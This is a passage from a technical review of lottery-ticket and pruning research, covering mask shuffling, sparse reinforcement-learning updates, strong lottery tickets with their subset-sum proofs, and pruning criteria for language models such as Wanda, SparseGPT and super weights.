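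Su and colleagues concluded that learning rate rewinding passes their checks, but they had only shuffled the values of its surviving weights and halved the data used to choose the mask. Neither check randomises the mask's positions within each layer. Frankle and colleagues shuffled those positions in masks taken from trained networks, and accuracy fell. SNIP and SynFlow also became sensitive to shuffling when applied later in training. Information about which individual weights to keep therefore seems to build up as the network trains. This may not take long, because *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* reports masks found near initialisation in ResNet-20 that do worse when shuffled, especially at high sparsity.

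### Different tickets from the same starting weights

A mask whose positions matter may still be one of many good ones. Grosse and Backes (2020), in *How many winning tickets are there in one DNN?*, ran iterative pruning five times from each of five sets of starting weights, with the training examples in random order. Every run produced a different mask. At 80% sparsity on Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the overlaps between masks were scattered around the roughly 10% expected by chance. Overlap rose above chance only when the researchers fixed part of the randomness in training.

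This fits the earlier finding that most networks are unstable at initialisation, since runs that end in different places should differ in which weights are large. Some of these masks are not winning tickets in the strict sense, though, because accuracy in the small networks was already falling when sparsity reached 80%. Different iterative pruning methods also produce tickets with different connections, as *Bespoke vs. Prêt-à-Porter Lottery Tickets* (Paganini and Forde, 2020) found across 28 combinations of image task and architecture.

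If each ticket is partly an accident, the weights that several tickets share might be the important ones. Paganini and Forde kept the weights that survived across different tasks, and these "consensus" subnetworks trained about as well as ordinary tickets. In *COLT*, Hossain, Rakib and colleagues (2022) divided the training data into parts, trained a copy of the network on each, and kept only the weights that survived pruning in every copy. Their tickets were as accurate as those from iterative magnitude pruning and took fewer rounds to find.

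Nasif, Jahin and Mridha (2025), in *Disentangled Lottery Tickets*, argue that keeping only the weights two masks share discards something useful. They propose that the shared weights form a general core, while the weights found in only one mask hold knowledge specific to one part of the data. They therefore predict that the union of the masks will outperform the intersection. The paper is a research plan with anticipated results, so this prediction is untested. A test would also need to control for size. If each mask keeps 10% of the weights and half of each mask is shared, the intersection keeps 5% and the union 15%, so the union could win simply because it is three times as large.

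There is some evidence that combining subnetworks of a trained network can produce new abilities. *Circuit Compositions* (2024) describes circuits in a transformer for simple operations such as reversing or repeating a sequence. The union of the "reverse" and "echo" circuits reached 31% accuracy on a "swap" task that neither could perform alone. But those circuits ran with trained weights, so the result is weak evidence about which subnetworks are worth training.

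### Subnetworks of pretrained models

The question changes when the starting weights are pretrained. The first studies used BERT, a 2018 Google language model trained to fill in missing words. In 2020 Tianlong Chen and colleagues applied iterative magnitude pruning to it and found subnetworks at 40% to 90% sparsity, depending on the task, that could be fine-tuned to the full model's accuracy. Random masks of the same size did clearly worse. The same year, Sai Prasanna, Anna Rogers and Anna Rumshisky removed whole attention heads and MLPs from BERT, then fine-tuned the rest. Subnetworks made from the highest-scoring parts did best, but even those made from the lowest-scoring parts remained highly trainable. Apparently most of BERT's parts were useful, so training could largely make up for a poor choice.

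More recently, researchers have kept every weight and studied how many need to change. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better answers. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights were unchanged, to within 0.00001. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

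They then repeated the training on two models, freezing the weights that had not changed the first time. One model scored 72.2% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 69.8% when all weights could change, and the other also improved on average. When they changed only the random seed, about 60% of the weights altered in one run were also altered in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance. Reinforcement learning therefore tends to change certain weights, but the exact set varies between runs.

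Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the sparse updates mainly to training on text to which the model already assigns a high probability. Supervised training on a model's own correct answers left 91% of its weights unchanged, while a preference-training method applied to unfamiliar text left under 8% unchanged.

The share of weights that stay unchanged also depends partly on rounding, the size of the updates and the length of training. Models usually store weights in a 16-bit format that cannot register a change smaller than about 1/256 of the weight, as *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains. A weight of 0.5 has to move by roughly 0.002 before its stored value changes, and reinforcement learning uses such small steps that many updates are rounded away. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) allows for this rounding and still finds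 sparser updates than in supervised fine-tuning, although in one of its models only 36.3% of the weights stayed the same. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that the unchanged share shrinks as training continues.

If training changes only some weights, it may not matter which ones it can change. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* tests this for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer, using Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. For each of several mathematics and sorting tests, 20 random masks each let training change only 1% of the weights. Nearly all of the resulting models matched or beat full training. With five masks at each higher sparsity, results remained reasonably good down to 0.05% of the weights but fell sharply at 0.01%, about 49,000 weights in the smaller model.

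Two random 1% masks have a Jaccard similarity (shared weights divided by all weights in either mask) of 0.005, so the tiny overlap between successful masks, which the study emphasizes, is what chance would produce. The high number of random masks that worked is the informative result. Training with random masks also beat training only the first or last layer, though it collapsed more often than full training.

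The claim that the identity of the weights hardly matters now looks too strong. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, scored each weight by how strongly it affects the probabilities of the model's own answers:

```
F_i = average of (∂ log π(y|x) / ∂θ_i)²
```

The average is over prompts x and the answers y that the model generates, and π(y|x) is the probability the model gives to answer y for prompt x. The expected gradient for weight i is provably at most √F_i times a factor set by the training signal, so a weight that barely affects the answers can have only a small expected gradient.

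When Qwen3-1.7B was trained on mathematics with masks fixed in advance, the highest-scoring 0.1% of weights recovered 85% of the gain from full training, and the highest-scoring 5% recovered 99%. At every size tested, masks chosen by score substantially outperformed random ones. Random masks may be good enough in some settings, but a measurement that takes little compute can identify much better ones before training.

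### Freezing weights and deleting them

The 1% "tickets" in these experiments are not small networks. If Δ is the total change that training makes, the two uses of a mask are:

```
freezing:   θ + m⊙Δ
deleting:   m⊙θ
```

Freezing leaves all the pretrained weights at work and limits only which of them can move. Deleting removes whatever the masked weights were doing.

The first neuron of the small matrix used earlier shows the difference. Its weights are 0.9, −0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, and its output is 0.7 when all four inputs are 1. To raise that output to 0.8, training can increase any one of the four weights by 0.1 while the others stay frozen. If a mask instead deletes all but one weight, the output becomes 0.9, −0.8, 0.5 or 0.1, depending on which weight it keeps.

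The example also suggests why sensitivity matters. If the third input is always 0, changing its weight has no effect, and if it is 0.01, the weight has to rise by 10. Small random masks may therefore need bigger steps, and *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* used a learning rate 100 times higher for its 1% masks than for full training.

A task with many examples requires many such adjustments at once, and enough free weights to make them all. The theory in *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* assumes that each training step needs to change the model in only r important directions, each spread over many weights. A random set of somewhat more than r weights can then approximate the required change. The paper estimates r ≈ 44 for the smaller model from 150 gradients, so the estimate could not have exceeded 150. Training deteriorated even with about 49,000 free weights, roughly a thousand times the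 estimate. The theory plausibly explains why many masks work, but it does not predict the number of free weights below which they stop working.

### Where pruned networks collapse

Accuracy also collapses when too many weights are deleted, and two groups of physicists have studied this in small networks. Pesce, He and Caldarelli (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Neural Networks Pruning*, removed the smallest weights in 5,000 steps, retraining after each. A four-layer network that started at 97% accuracy on MNIST collapsed when fewer than 1% of its connections remained. On KMNIST, a harder set of handwritten Japanese characters, it degraded earlier and collapsed near 1.2%. They describe the collapse as a phase transition, in which accuracy near the critical density p_c follows (p − p_c)^μ, where p is the fraction of connections left. The data for the four-layer network on KMNIST were too noisy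 to estimate the exponent μ reliably.

Pesce and colleagues also tried the rewiring control. Starting from reset weights, rewired masks trained less well than the original network, but fully random masks of equal size could not be trained at all. From this, the researchers conclude that a large class of subnetworks with the same connection counts can learn similarly well. Random masks fail at this density partly because they cut some neurons off from all their inputs. If 1% of connections survive at random, a neuron with 100 inputs loses all of them about 37% of the time. But the evidence consists of training-loss curves, and the experiment included no mask shuffled within layers, so the effect of each neuron's connection count cannot be separated from that of each layer's total.

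Pan, Aggarwal and Pixley (2026), in *Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks*, removed neurons at random instead, without retraining afterwards. They varied the fractions removed during training and at testing separately, and averaged over 20 trained networks and 100 random removals for each. Networks trained with 10% of their neurons removed reached a transition when about 60% were removed at testing. Below that fraction, more training data reduced the test loss, and above it, more data increased the loss.

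The threshold depended on how many neurons were missing during training. With 70% of neurons missing at testing, extra data helped only networks that had trained with between about 25% and 70% missing. Networks trained with fewer missing had not learned to work without so many neurons, and those trained with more missing could not learn the task. Since each test chose its neurons at random, these thresholds describe the average subnetwork, and a well-chosen one could still work beyond them.

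## Good subnetworks inside untrained networks

Training adjusted the weights of every subnetwork in the last two sections, either before or after pruning. A strong lottery ticket keeps its random starting weights, and training changes only the mask. Experiments have found such masks and proofs show that they exist, but the two kinds of evidence match less closely than one might expect.

### Training a mask over random weights

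Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, found the first of these masks and called them supermasks. Without training the weights, their masked networks reached 86% accuracy on MNIST and 41% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives about 10%. They then learned the mask by giving each weight a probability of being kept, drawing a new mask from those probabilities at each step, and adjusting the probabilities by gradient descent. This raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 65.4%.

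Ramanujan and colleagues suspected that the random draws were holding the method back, since a large network almost never meets the same mask twice and the gradients become noisy. Their own method, edge-popup, has no random draws:

1. Fix the random weights, and give each one a score.
2. In every layer, keep the k% of weights with the highest scores, and run that subnetwork on a batch of examples.
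3. Update all the scores, including those of the weights left out, and go back to step 2.

The difficulty is in step 3. A tiny change in a score usually leaves the selection as it was, so the true gradient is zero. Edge-popup gets around this with a straight-through estimator, which ignores the selection when computing gradients and treats each score as if it multiplied its weight directly. The update is:

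```
s  ←  s − α · (∂L/∂I) · w · Z
```

Here s is the score, w the fixed weight, Z the sending neuron's output, I the receiving neuron's total input, L the loss and α the learning rate. A score rises when the weight's contribution, wZ, would move I in the direction that lowers the loss.

Suppose ∂L/∂I = −1 for a neuron, so the loss would fall if its input rose. Suppose also that the learning rate α is 0.1 and both sending neurons output 1. The subnetwork currently includes a weight of −0.4 with a score of 0.35 and leaves out a weight of 0.5 with a score of 0.30. The update changes these scores to 0.31 and 0.35, so the second weight replaces the first and the neuron's input rises by 0.9. Ramanujan and colleagues proved that such a swap lowers the loss on the current batch if the loss is smooth and the change in input is small.

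On ImageNet they kept 30% of the weights and tried two kinds of random values. One kind was drawn from the usual bell curve. The other gave every weight in a layer the same magnitude and a random sign. The scores are accuracies in percent.

| Network | Weights kept | Bell curve | Equal size, random sign | Dense network, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7.6 million | 61.71 | 68.6 | 76.1 |
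| ResNet-101 | 13 million | 66.15 | 72.3 | – |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 20.6 million | 67.95 | 73.3 | 78.1 |

The subnetwork's 73.3% accuracy matches that of a trained ResNet-34, which has 21.8 million weights, but is 4.8 points below that of a trained version of the Wide ResNet-50 it came from. The result also depended on giving all weights in a layer the same magnitude, and accuracy fell by more than five points without this. When magnitudes are equal, the mask can only choose connections with helpful signs, so this fits the earlier evidence that signs account for much of why a trained ticket works.

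Strong tickets are also much less sparse than the best winning tickets. Accuracy peaked when the subnetwork kept between 30% and 70% of the weights. Ramanujan and colleagues explain this by the number of possible masks, which is largest when about half the weights are kept. A layer of 100 weights has about 10^29 masks that keep 50 of them, but only about 2×10^13 that keep 10. Widening the network improved accuracy even when the number of kept weights stayed the same, which supports this explanation. On CIFAR-10, a sufficiently wide Conv-6 contained an untrained subnetwork with half the weights that was as accurate as the whole network after training.

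### Building one weight out of several

Ramanujan and colleagues used a counting argument to show that such subnetworks exist, but it applies to networks of unlimited width and does not show what width is enough. Later proofs do this by construction, showing how to imitate a trained target network one weight at a time.

Suppose the target has a weight of 0.62, and the random network has candidate weights of 0.9, −0.35, 0.41, −0.2 and 0.07. If the mask can keep only one, the best choice is 0.41, which is off by 0.21. But a neuron adds up its inputs, so the mask can keep 0.9, −0.35 and 0.07, which sum to exactly 0.62.

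The difference between using a single candidate and using a sum of candidates grows quickly as the required error ε shrinks. If candidates are uniformly random between −1 and 1, each has about a 1% chance of landing within 0.01 of the target, so it takes around 300 candidates to have a 95% chance of at least one match. The number needed is proportional to 1/ε. With sums, n candidates give 2^n subsets, or 32 for five candidates and more than a million for twenty. If the sums spread out reasonably evenly, the gaps between them shrink roughly in proportion to 2^−n, so a number of candidates proportional to log(1/ε) is enough. Making the error ten times smaller therefore takes ten times as many candidates when a single one must match, but only a few more when they can be summed.

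Counting subsets is not quite a proof, because their sums could bunch together. Five candidates of 0.3 each would have 32 subsets but only six different sums. George Lueker had ruled this out for uniform random numbers in 1998, while studying the subset-sum problem (choosing numbers from a list to hit a given total). Given

```
n ≥ C · log(2 / min(ε, δ))
```

candidates, where C is a constant, there is a probability of at least 1−δ that *every* target between −0.5 and 0.5 lies within ε of some subset's sum. Pensia, Nagle and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum*, applied this theorem to pruning.

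Lueker's theorem also holds for weights drawn from a normal distribution, or from any other distribution that has a uniform distribution mixed into it. It does not hold for equal-sized weights with random signs, because sums of +c and −c can only be whole multiples of c. Yet these weights worked best on ImageNet, so the theorem cannot explain that result.

### From one weight to a whole network

Real networks apply an activation function between layers. The proofs mostly use ReLU, written σ, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. The random network needs a hidden layer to imitate a connection that multiplies x by w. A hidden neuron with incoming weight a and outgoing weight b contributes b·σ(ax).

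When x is positive, only the neurons with positive a respond, and each contributes abx. The mask keeps a subset of them whose products ab add up to w. When x is negative, only the neurons with negative a respond, and the mask keeps a subset of those whose products also add up to w. Together, the two subsets compute wx for any x. The random network has to be twice as deep as its target because of the extra hidden layer.

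A target neuron with d inputs needs d groups of these hidden neurons, one group per input. Pensia and colleagues let all the neurons in a target layer share the groups. The mask connects each hidden neuron to a single input. Each output neuron has its own weights from the hidden neurons, so the mask can keep a different subset for each. Without sharing, the width would grow with d² instead of roughly with d. The proof covers only targets whose weight matrices never lengthen a vector (spectral norm at most 1), because errors could otherwise grow as they pass through later layers.

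For a target of width d and depth l, the random network then needs depth 2l and a width of about

```
C · d · log(dl / min(ε, δ))
```

With probability at least 1−δ, the random network contains a subnetwork whose output is within ε of the target's for every input vector of length at most 1. A single random network contains such subnetworks for all targets of that size at once.

This was a large improvement on the first proof, by Malach and colleagues a few months earlier. They had approximated each weight with only two hidden neurons, and needed about 1/ε² candidates to find a suitable pair. *Logarithmic Pruning is All You Need* (Orseau, Hutter and Rivasplata, 2020) restates that bound with its constants. For a target with three layers of 100 neurons, and with ε and δ both at 0.01, the bound is about 9×10^17 neurons in each added layer. Pensia and colleagues' formula gives about 1,500C, where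 C is the unspecified constant.

Orseau and colleagues independently reached a logarithmic bound by writing each weight in something like binary. A weight of 0.62, for example, is close to 1/2 + 1/8, so the mask keeps those two fractions and removes the others. Uniform draws rarely produce the very small fractions, so they drew their random weights from a distribution concentrated near zero. They conjectured that uniform weights would also work, and Pensia and colleagues proved this using a narrower network. Orseau and colleagues could also drop the limit on the target's weight matrices, though the number of neurons per weight then grows with depth.

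The logarithm is unavoidable for shallow networks. A mask holds one bit per random weight, while specifying a target weight to within ε takes about log₂(1/ε) bits, so each target weight requires at least that many random ones. Pensia and colleagues made this precise for two-layer networks, where the width must be at least proportional to d·log(1/ε).

The bit count also shows that a strong ticket's ability comes from its mask. The random network contains close copies of every network of the target's size, good or bad. Its weights hold no information about the task, so all of that information must be in the mask.

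### Finding the mask

None of these theorems shows that anyone can find the mask efficiently. Orseau and colleagues assume an "oracle" that supplies the best one. The subset-sum construction is more concrete, but it starts from the target's weights, so the target has to be trained first.

Pensia and colleagues imitated a trained two-layer MNIST classifier with 397,000 weights and an accuracy of 97.19%. For each weight, they drew about 21 random candidates and used an optimisation program to choose the subset whose sum was closest to that weight. The imitation was as accurate as the original, but finding the subsets took 21.5 hours on 36 processor cores. Subset-sum problems are NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves all of them quickly.

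Without a trained target, no efficient method is guaranteed to find the best mask. Edge-popup often finds good ones, but it saves little computation compared with ordinary training.

### Attention heads and transformers

Early evidence that transformers contain strong tickets came from translation. In *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021) drew a single layer of random weights and applied a different mask to it for each layer of the model. The resulting subnetworks scored 29.45 BLEU on the smaller IWSLT14 benchmark and 17.29 on the larger WMT14, roughly 85% and 63% of what trained transformers achieved. With token embeddings from a trained model, the scores rose to 34.14 and 25.24, or 98% and 92%. Much of the performance on WMT14, the harder benchmark, therefore depended on the trained embeddings.

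The proofs did not cover attention until Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues (2025), in *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms*, extended them. An attention head decides how strongly one token attends to another by multiplying the first token's vector by a query matrix and the second's by a key matrix, then taking the inner product of the results. Pruning one random matrix cannot in general imitate an arbitrary matrix, so matching the query and key matrices separately would fail. The head, however, only ever uses their product:

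```
score(i, j)  =  x_i · (W_Q · W_Kᵀ) · x_j
```

The product of two random matrices behaves like the two-layer network in the earlier proof. Each entry of the product is a sum of many random terms, and the masks determine which terms are included. The value and output matrices, which determine what information the head passes on, form a second such pair. Because attention already contains these pairs, the random version needs no extra layers.

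For an input dimension d and H heads, each random head needs an internal dimension roughly proportional to d·log(Hd^(3/2)/ε), with a further term inside the logarithm for the size of the inputs. The theorem assumes that the inputs are bounded, that the target's matrices never lengthen a vector, and that the random values are larger in the query and key matrices than in the others. The error bound does not depend on the length of the text.

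The required heads are very wide. At the vector size and head count of Llama-3.1-8B, an error of 0.01 requires an internal dimension of at least about 140,000, multiplied by the unspecified constant, while the model's real heads have a dimension of 128. Otsuka and colleagues also prove a version for whole transformers, but only without normalisation layers, which practically all language models have. The width this version requires grows roughly with the square of the number of layers, because the logarithms in its bound contain exponents that grow at that rate.

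Otsuka and colleagues tested the theorem directly on a very small task, in which a single head read a series of points moving around a circle and estimated their speed. They trained a target head, then used an optimisation program to imitate it by pruning random heads. The error fell as 0.8·e^(−0.06n), where n is the internal dimension. The theorem predicts this exponential decline, but at this rate an error of 0.01 takes about 73 dimensions, even though the head's inputs are vectors of two numbers. Errors also accumulated as they stacked more layers.

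They then used edge-popup on randomly initialised GPT-2 models, with normalisation included, keeping 30% of the weights and training the masks on Wikipedia text. Multiplying the random query and key weights by about 2.8, the factor from the proof, brought the loss closer to that of trained models. Smaller and larger factors did worse. This is decent evidence that the theory describes something real about attention, since the proof was not tuned to GPT-2.

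Like the earlier proofs, the theorem concerns a random network much wider than its target, so it is not evidence that trained language models work this way. The theorem would still hold if a trained model contained no good smaller subnetwork.

### Removing neurons instead of weights

All of these constructions remove individual weights. Malach and colleagues showed that in a network with one hidden layer, removing whole neurons is about as powerful as leaving the hidden neurons random and training only the output weights. That method cannot efficiently approximate even some single ReLU neurons. But the known examples of this failure involved neurons with a very large bias (a constant added to the input), so the bias might have caused it.

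In *Structured vs. Unstructured Pruning*, Ferré, Giroire and colleagues (2026) found that removing whole neurons is still weaker than removing single weights when there is no bias. They prune a random network with one hidden layer to approximate a single ReLU neuron with d inputs. Removing single weights can approximate this target to within ε if the network starts with about d·log(d/ε) hidden neurons. Removing whole neurons requires at least about d/ε hidden neurons when the output weights are all 1, unless the network is exponentially wide in d. When the output weights are random too, it requires at least about √d·log(d)/ε.

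With 100 inputs, reducing the error from 0.01 to 0.0001 multiplies the first requirement by 1.5 and the other two by 100. The gap grows exponentially with the number of correct digits. This matters most for deep networks, where errors accumulate and every neuron has to be very accurate.

The proof considers inputs along a straight line, where a ReLU neuron's output is flat on one side of a breakpoint and sloped on the other. The target has one breakpoint, and each neuron that the mask keeps adds another at a random place. The kept neurons can imitate the target only if they have one breakpoint in the right place and all the others cancel out. Ferré and colleagues divide the line into short segments of length ε. While most segments are still free of stray breakpoints, another neuron is more likely to add a stray breakpoint to a clean segment than to cancel an existing one. The probability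 that all the stray breakpoints cancel is therefore exponentially small, and they must cancel on about d/2 independent lines at once. Below the stated width, there are too few subsets of neurons to offset this small probability.

Removing individual weights avoids the problem because it can leave a hidden neuron with only one input, so that the neuron can serve as a small adjustable part. A mask over whole neurons must keep or remove all of a neuron's random weights together.

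The result covers one target neuron and one hidden layer, and Ferré and colleagues leave deeper networks and other activation functions as open questions. They suspect that the true requirement for neuron removal is even higher and grows exponentially with d. Structured pruning of trained models could still work, because their neurons are not random and engineers can retrain the remaining weights.

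### Storing a mask instead of weights

Strong tickets take little storage, because a computer can regenerate the random weights from a short seed and only has to store that seed and the mask. For the Wide ResNet-50, a mask with one bit for each of 69 million weights takes about 8.6 megabytes, compared with 87 megabytes for a trained ResNet-34 at 32 bits per weight. This comparison somewhat overstates the mask's advantage, because engineers can also store trained weights in far fewer than 32 bits each.

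*TicketLLM* (Okoshi, Otsuka and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. The researchers found existing mask-training methods too slow at that scale and developed Adaptive Supermask, which needs less computation. It learns masks with several bits per weight, which can record more than whether to keep a connection. TicketLLM reached a perplexity of 13.54 at about 50% sparsity. BitNet b1.58, a model trained with weights of only −1, 0 or 1, had a perplexity of 13.62 at about 33% sparsity, using the same memory per connection.

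That makes random weights with a learned mask competitive with one of the best-known low-bit designs, although the difference in perplexity is only 0.6%. The comparison does not show how either model compares with one trained at ordinary precision. TicketLLM also differs from the original hypothesis, because with several bits per connection, training the mask becomes much like training a network with coarse weights. *Unlocking the Potential of Extremely Low-Bit Sparse Transformers through Adaptive Multi-bit Supermasks*, an earlier version of the work, presents the model as a combination of pruning, low-bit storage and random weights.

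## How weights are scored for removal in language models

Unlike a random network, a trained language model already has abilities, so the mask only has to preserve them. Engineers usually want to remove half the weights or more in one pass, without the repeated training that iterative magnitude pruning requires. To do this, they need a score for each weight that predicts how much damage removing it would do.

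### Keeping each layer's output

The most direct score would be the rise in the model's error after deleting a weight. Measuring that for every weight in an 8-billion-parameter model would take 8 billion test runs, and would still miss what happens when many weights go at once. Most methods instead take one weight matrix at a time and try to keep its output close to the original on a small sample of text. Frantar and Alistarh (2023), in *SparseGPT*, write the goal as:

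```
minimise over m and Ŵ:    ‖WX − (m⊙Ŵ)X‖²
```

Here W is the original matrix, m is the mask, and Ŵ holds the remaining weights, which may take new values. X has one row for each input to the matrix and one column for each token in the sample. The double bars mean the sum of the squared entries.

Each row of W produces one output, so the errors of different rows simply add up. If pruning changes a row w by δ, the error for that row is:

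```
δHδᵀ  =  Σ δ_j² H_jj  +  Σ δ_i δ_j H_ij  (over i ≠ j),     where H = XXᵀ
```

The diagonal entry H_jj is the squared size of input j over the whole sample, and H_ij shows how far inputs i and j rise and fall together. Deleting weight j and leaving the rest alone costs w_j²·H_jj. Three widely used criteria differ in how much of H they take into account:

```
magnitude    |w_j|                 none of H
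Wanda        |w_j| · ‖X_j‖         the diagonal of H
SparseGPT    w_j² / [H⁻¹]_jj       all of H
```

X_j is the row of X for input j, and its norm ‖X_j‖ is the square root of H_jj. All three methods remove the weights with the lowest scores.

### Weight size and input size

Magnitude pruning needs no sample text, but it works well only if the inputs are of similar size. Suppose a neuron has weights of 0.9 and 0.3, and the norms of their inputs are 0.1 and 2.0:

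```
                      weight 0.9      weight 0.3
input norm            0.1             2.0
magnitude score       0.9             0.3
Wanda score           0.09            0.6
error if removed      0.0081          0.36
```

*A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Wanda, which scores each weight by its absolute value times the norm of its input over a set of sample text. Magnitude pruning uses the absolute value alone. Suppose a layer has weights of 0.3 and 0.9, and the input to the first has 20 times the norm of the input to the second. Magnitude pruning removes the 0.3, while Wanda removes the 0.9, which adds about 44 times less squared error to the layer's output. Wanda's score is the square root of the squared error from deleting one weight, so it ranks single deletions exactly. When several weights are deleted,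 the error also depends on correlations between their inputs, which the score ignores.

The quality of the pruned model also depends on which weights are compared with each other. Wanda compares each weight only with others in the same row, so every output loses the same share of its weights. For LLaMA-7B at 50% sparsity, this gave a perplexity of 7.26, against 7.95 when weights were compared across the whole matrix. With magnitude scores, switching from whole-matrix to row comparisons improved perplexity from 17.29 to 13.41.

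Comparing weights within each column helped magnitude pruning even more, lowering perplexity to 8.86. All the weights in a column multiply the same input, so magnitude pruning and Wanda remove the same weights under this comparison. Magnitude pruning therefore seems to fail mostly because it removes too many of the weights applied to a few important inputs. Sun, Liu and colleagues found no advantage to comparing weights row by row in image classifiers.

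### Compensating for removed weights

Wanda leaves the remaining weights as they were. SparseGPT adjusts them to make up for each deletion, which helps when inputs carry overlapping information. Take two inputs with a mean of zero, a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and weights of 1 and 0.5. Averaged over tokens, H and its inverse are:

```
H  =  1.0   0.8        H⁻¹  =   2.78  -2.22
      0.8   1.0                -2.22   2.78
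```

Deleting the second weight costs 0.5², or 0.25. But the first input partly predicts the second, so raising the first weight from 1 to 1.4 recovers some of the lost contribution and cuts the error to 0.09. SparseGPT's score gives this figure directly, as 0.25 divided by 2.78. The general rule for the adjustment is:

```
δ  =  −(w_j / [H⁻¹]_jj) · (column j of H⁻¹)
```

This sets weight j to zero and adjusts the others to minimise the error. The formula comes from Optimal Brain Surgeon, which used it to approximate the error of a whole network. For a single layer it is exact, because the layer's error is a quadratic function of the weights. If the inputs are uncorrelated, H is diagonal, so the other weights stay the same and the score becomes the square of Wanda's.

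Wanda and SparseGPT can choose different weights when inputs are correlated. Suppose three inputs with mean 0 and variance 1 have weights of 1, 1 and 0.6, and only the first two are correlated, at 0.9. Wanda removes the weight of 0.6, which produces a mean squared output error of 0.36. SparseGPT removes one of the larger weights and raises the other to 1.9, which produces an error of 0.19. Without that adjustment, the error would be 1.

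An exact solution would need a separate matrix inverse for every row, because each row has its own mask. SparseGPT avoids this by processing columns from left to right and adjusting only the weights to the right of each deletion, so that all rows can share one sequence of inverses. It chooses the mask 128 columns at a time, using weights that already reflect earlier deletions. Frantar and Alistarh used it to prune Meta's 175-billion-parameter model, OPT-175B, in about four hours on one graphics processor. Sun, Liu and colleagues computed Wanda's scores for LLaMA-7B in 0.54 seconds, compared with 203 seconds for SparseGPT.

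The two methods also support slightly different claims about what a trained model contains. Wanda returns m⊙θ, a subnetwork made entirely of the model's own weights, while SparseGPT returns m⊙θ′, whose weights are close but not equal to the originals.

### How much the criterion matters

Magnitude pruning fails badly on the largest models. At 50% sparsity, it raised the perplexity of OPT-175B from 8.35 to about 43,000, while SparseGPT gave a perplexity of 8.21 at the same sparsity. Frantar and Alistarh found that magnitude pruning could remove only about 10% of this model's weights before quality suffered, compared with up to 60% for SparseGPT. For BLOOM-176B, which is similar in size, the limit for magnitude pruning was 30%.

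Wanda and SparseGPT are much closer in perplexity. For LLaMA-7B at 50% sparsity, they reached 7.26 and 7.22, against 5.68 for the dense model. Adjusting the weights that Wanda kept did not improve perplexity at that level (7.32). At 70% sparsity, the adjustment cut perplexity from 84.50 to 29.65, but the model was still poor. Adjustment seems to help mainly when pruning has removed weights that the layer needed.

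At moderate sparsity, a pruned subnetwork can outperform a dense model of about the same size. LLaMA-65B with half its weights removed by Wanda averaged 66.7% on seven tests, while the dense LLaMA-30B averaged 65.4%. The advantage generally disappeared under the stricter 2:4 pattern.

The three criteria give clearly different results at 60% sparsity. *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* (Xu, Xing and colleagues, 2026), which mainly studies the choice of sample text, applied all three to LLaMA-3.1-8B. Wanda and SparseGPT used sample text from C4, a collection of web pages. The table gives retention, the pruned model's score as a percentage of the dense model's on the same tasks.

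| Criterion | General | Commonsense | Code | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 14.5 | 20.4 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 9.5 |
| Wanda | 41.7 | 80.6 | 1.3 | 12.4 | 34.0 |
| SparseGPT | 60.7 | 84.4 | 0.4 | 14.5 | 40.0 |

The commonsense figure for magnitude pruning looks too low. The two commonsense tests are multiple-choice, one with two options and the other with four, so random guessing should retain at least 37.5%. Using that value would raise the average only to about 14, which leaves the ranking unchanged. The ranking was the same on Qwen2.5-7B, with averages of 14.5, 47.6 and 50.1.

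SparseGPT's lead over Wanda comes almost entirely from the general tasks, which test word prediction and factual recall. All three methods nearly eliminated coding ability, and a better criterion did not help. The loss also grows quickly with sparsity, with SparseGPT's average on LLaMA-3.1-8B falling from 93.3 at 30% sparsity to 62.1 at 50%.

Newer criteria bring smaller gains than the earlier step from magnitude pruning to methods that take the inputs into account. *The Sparsity Whisperer* (2026) tested several criteria on Llama 2 70B with the 2:4 pattern. The dense model averaged 65.2% on six tests. Pruning reduced this to 54.8% with magnitude, 57.1% with either Wanda or SparseGPT, and 58.4% with Whisper, the best new method. Wanda and SparseGPT, which take the inputs into account, recovered 2.3 of the roughly 10 points that magnitude pruning had lost, and Whisper recovered about 1.3 more.

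### A few very large inputs

Scores that use the inputs do better because the inputs to a language model's layers vary greatly in size. Tim Dettmers and colleagues reported in 2022 that in models above roughly 6 billion parameters, a few entries of the hidden vectors are about 100 times larger than usual. Setting these entries to zero seriously harms the model's predictions. A weight of 0.01 on such an input contributes more than a weight of 0.9 on an ordinary one, but magnitude pruning removes the smaller weight first. Sun, Liu and colleagues designed Wanda to account for these outliers.

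Some outliers trace back to single weights. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found one in the third layer of Llama-7B whose removal wrecks the model:

| Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tests | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.1% | 5.67 |
| Without the super weight | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| Without 7,000 other very large weights | 69.2% | 6.08 |

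Some of the 7,000 weights were larger than the super weight, so its importance comes from its position. In Llama models, each MLP neuron multiplies two values, and a "down-projection" matrix, which contains the super weight, writes the results into the residual stream. The super weight multiplies a product that is already unusually large, which produces one enormous entry that the residual stream carries through the rest of the model.

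Yu, Wang and colleagues found super weights by running a single prompt and looking for a layer where both the input and the output of the down-projection had a spike. The position of the input spike gives the weight's column, and the position of the output spike gives its row. Most of the models they examined had no more than three super weights, and the most in any model was six.

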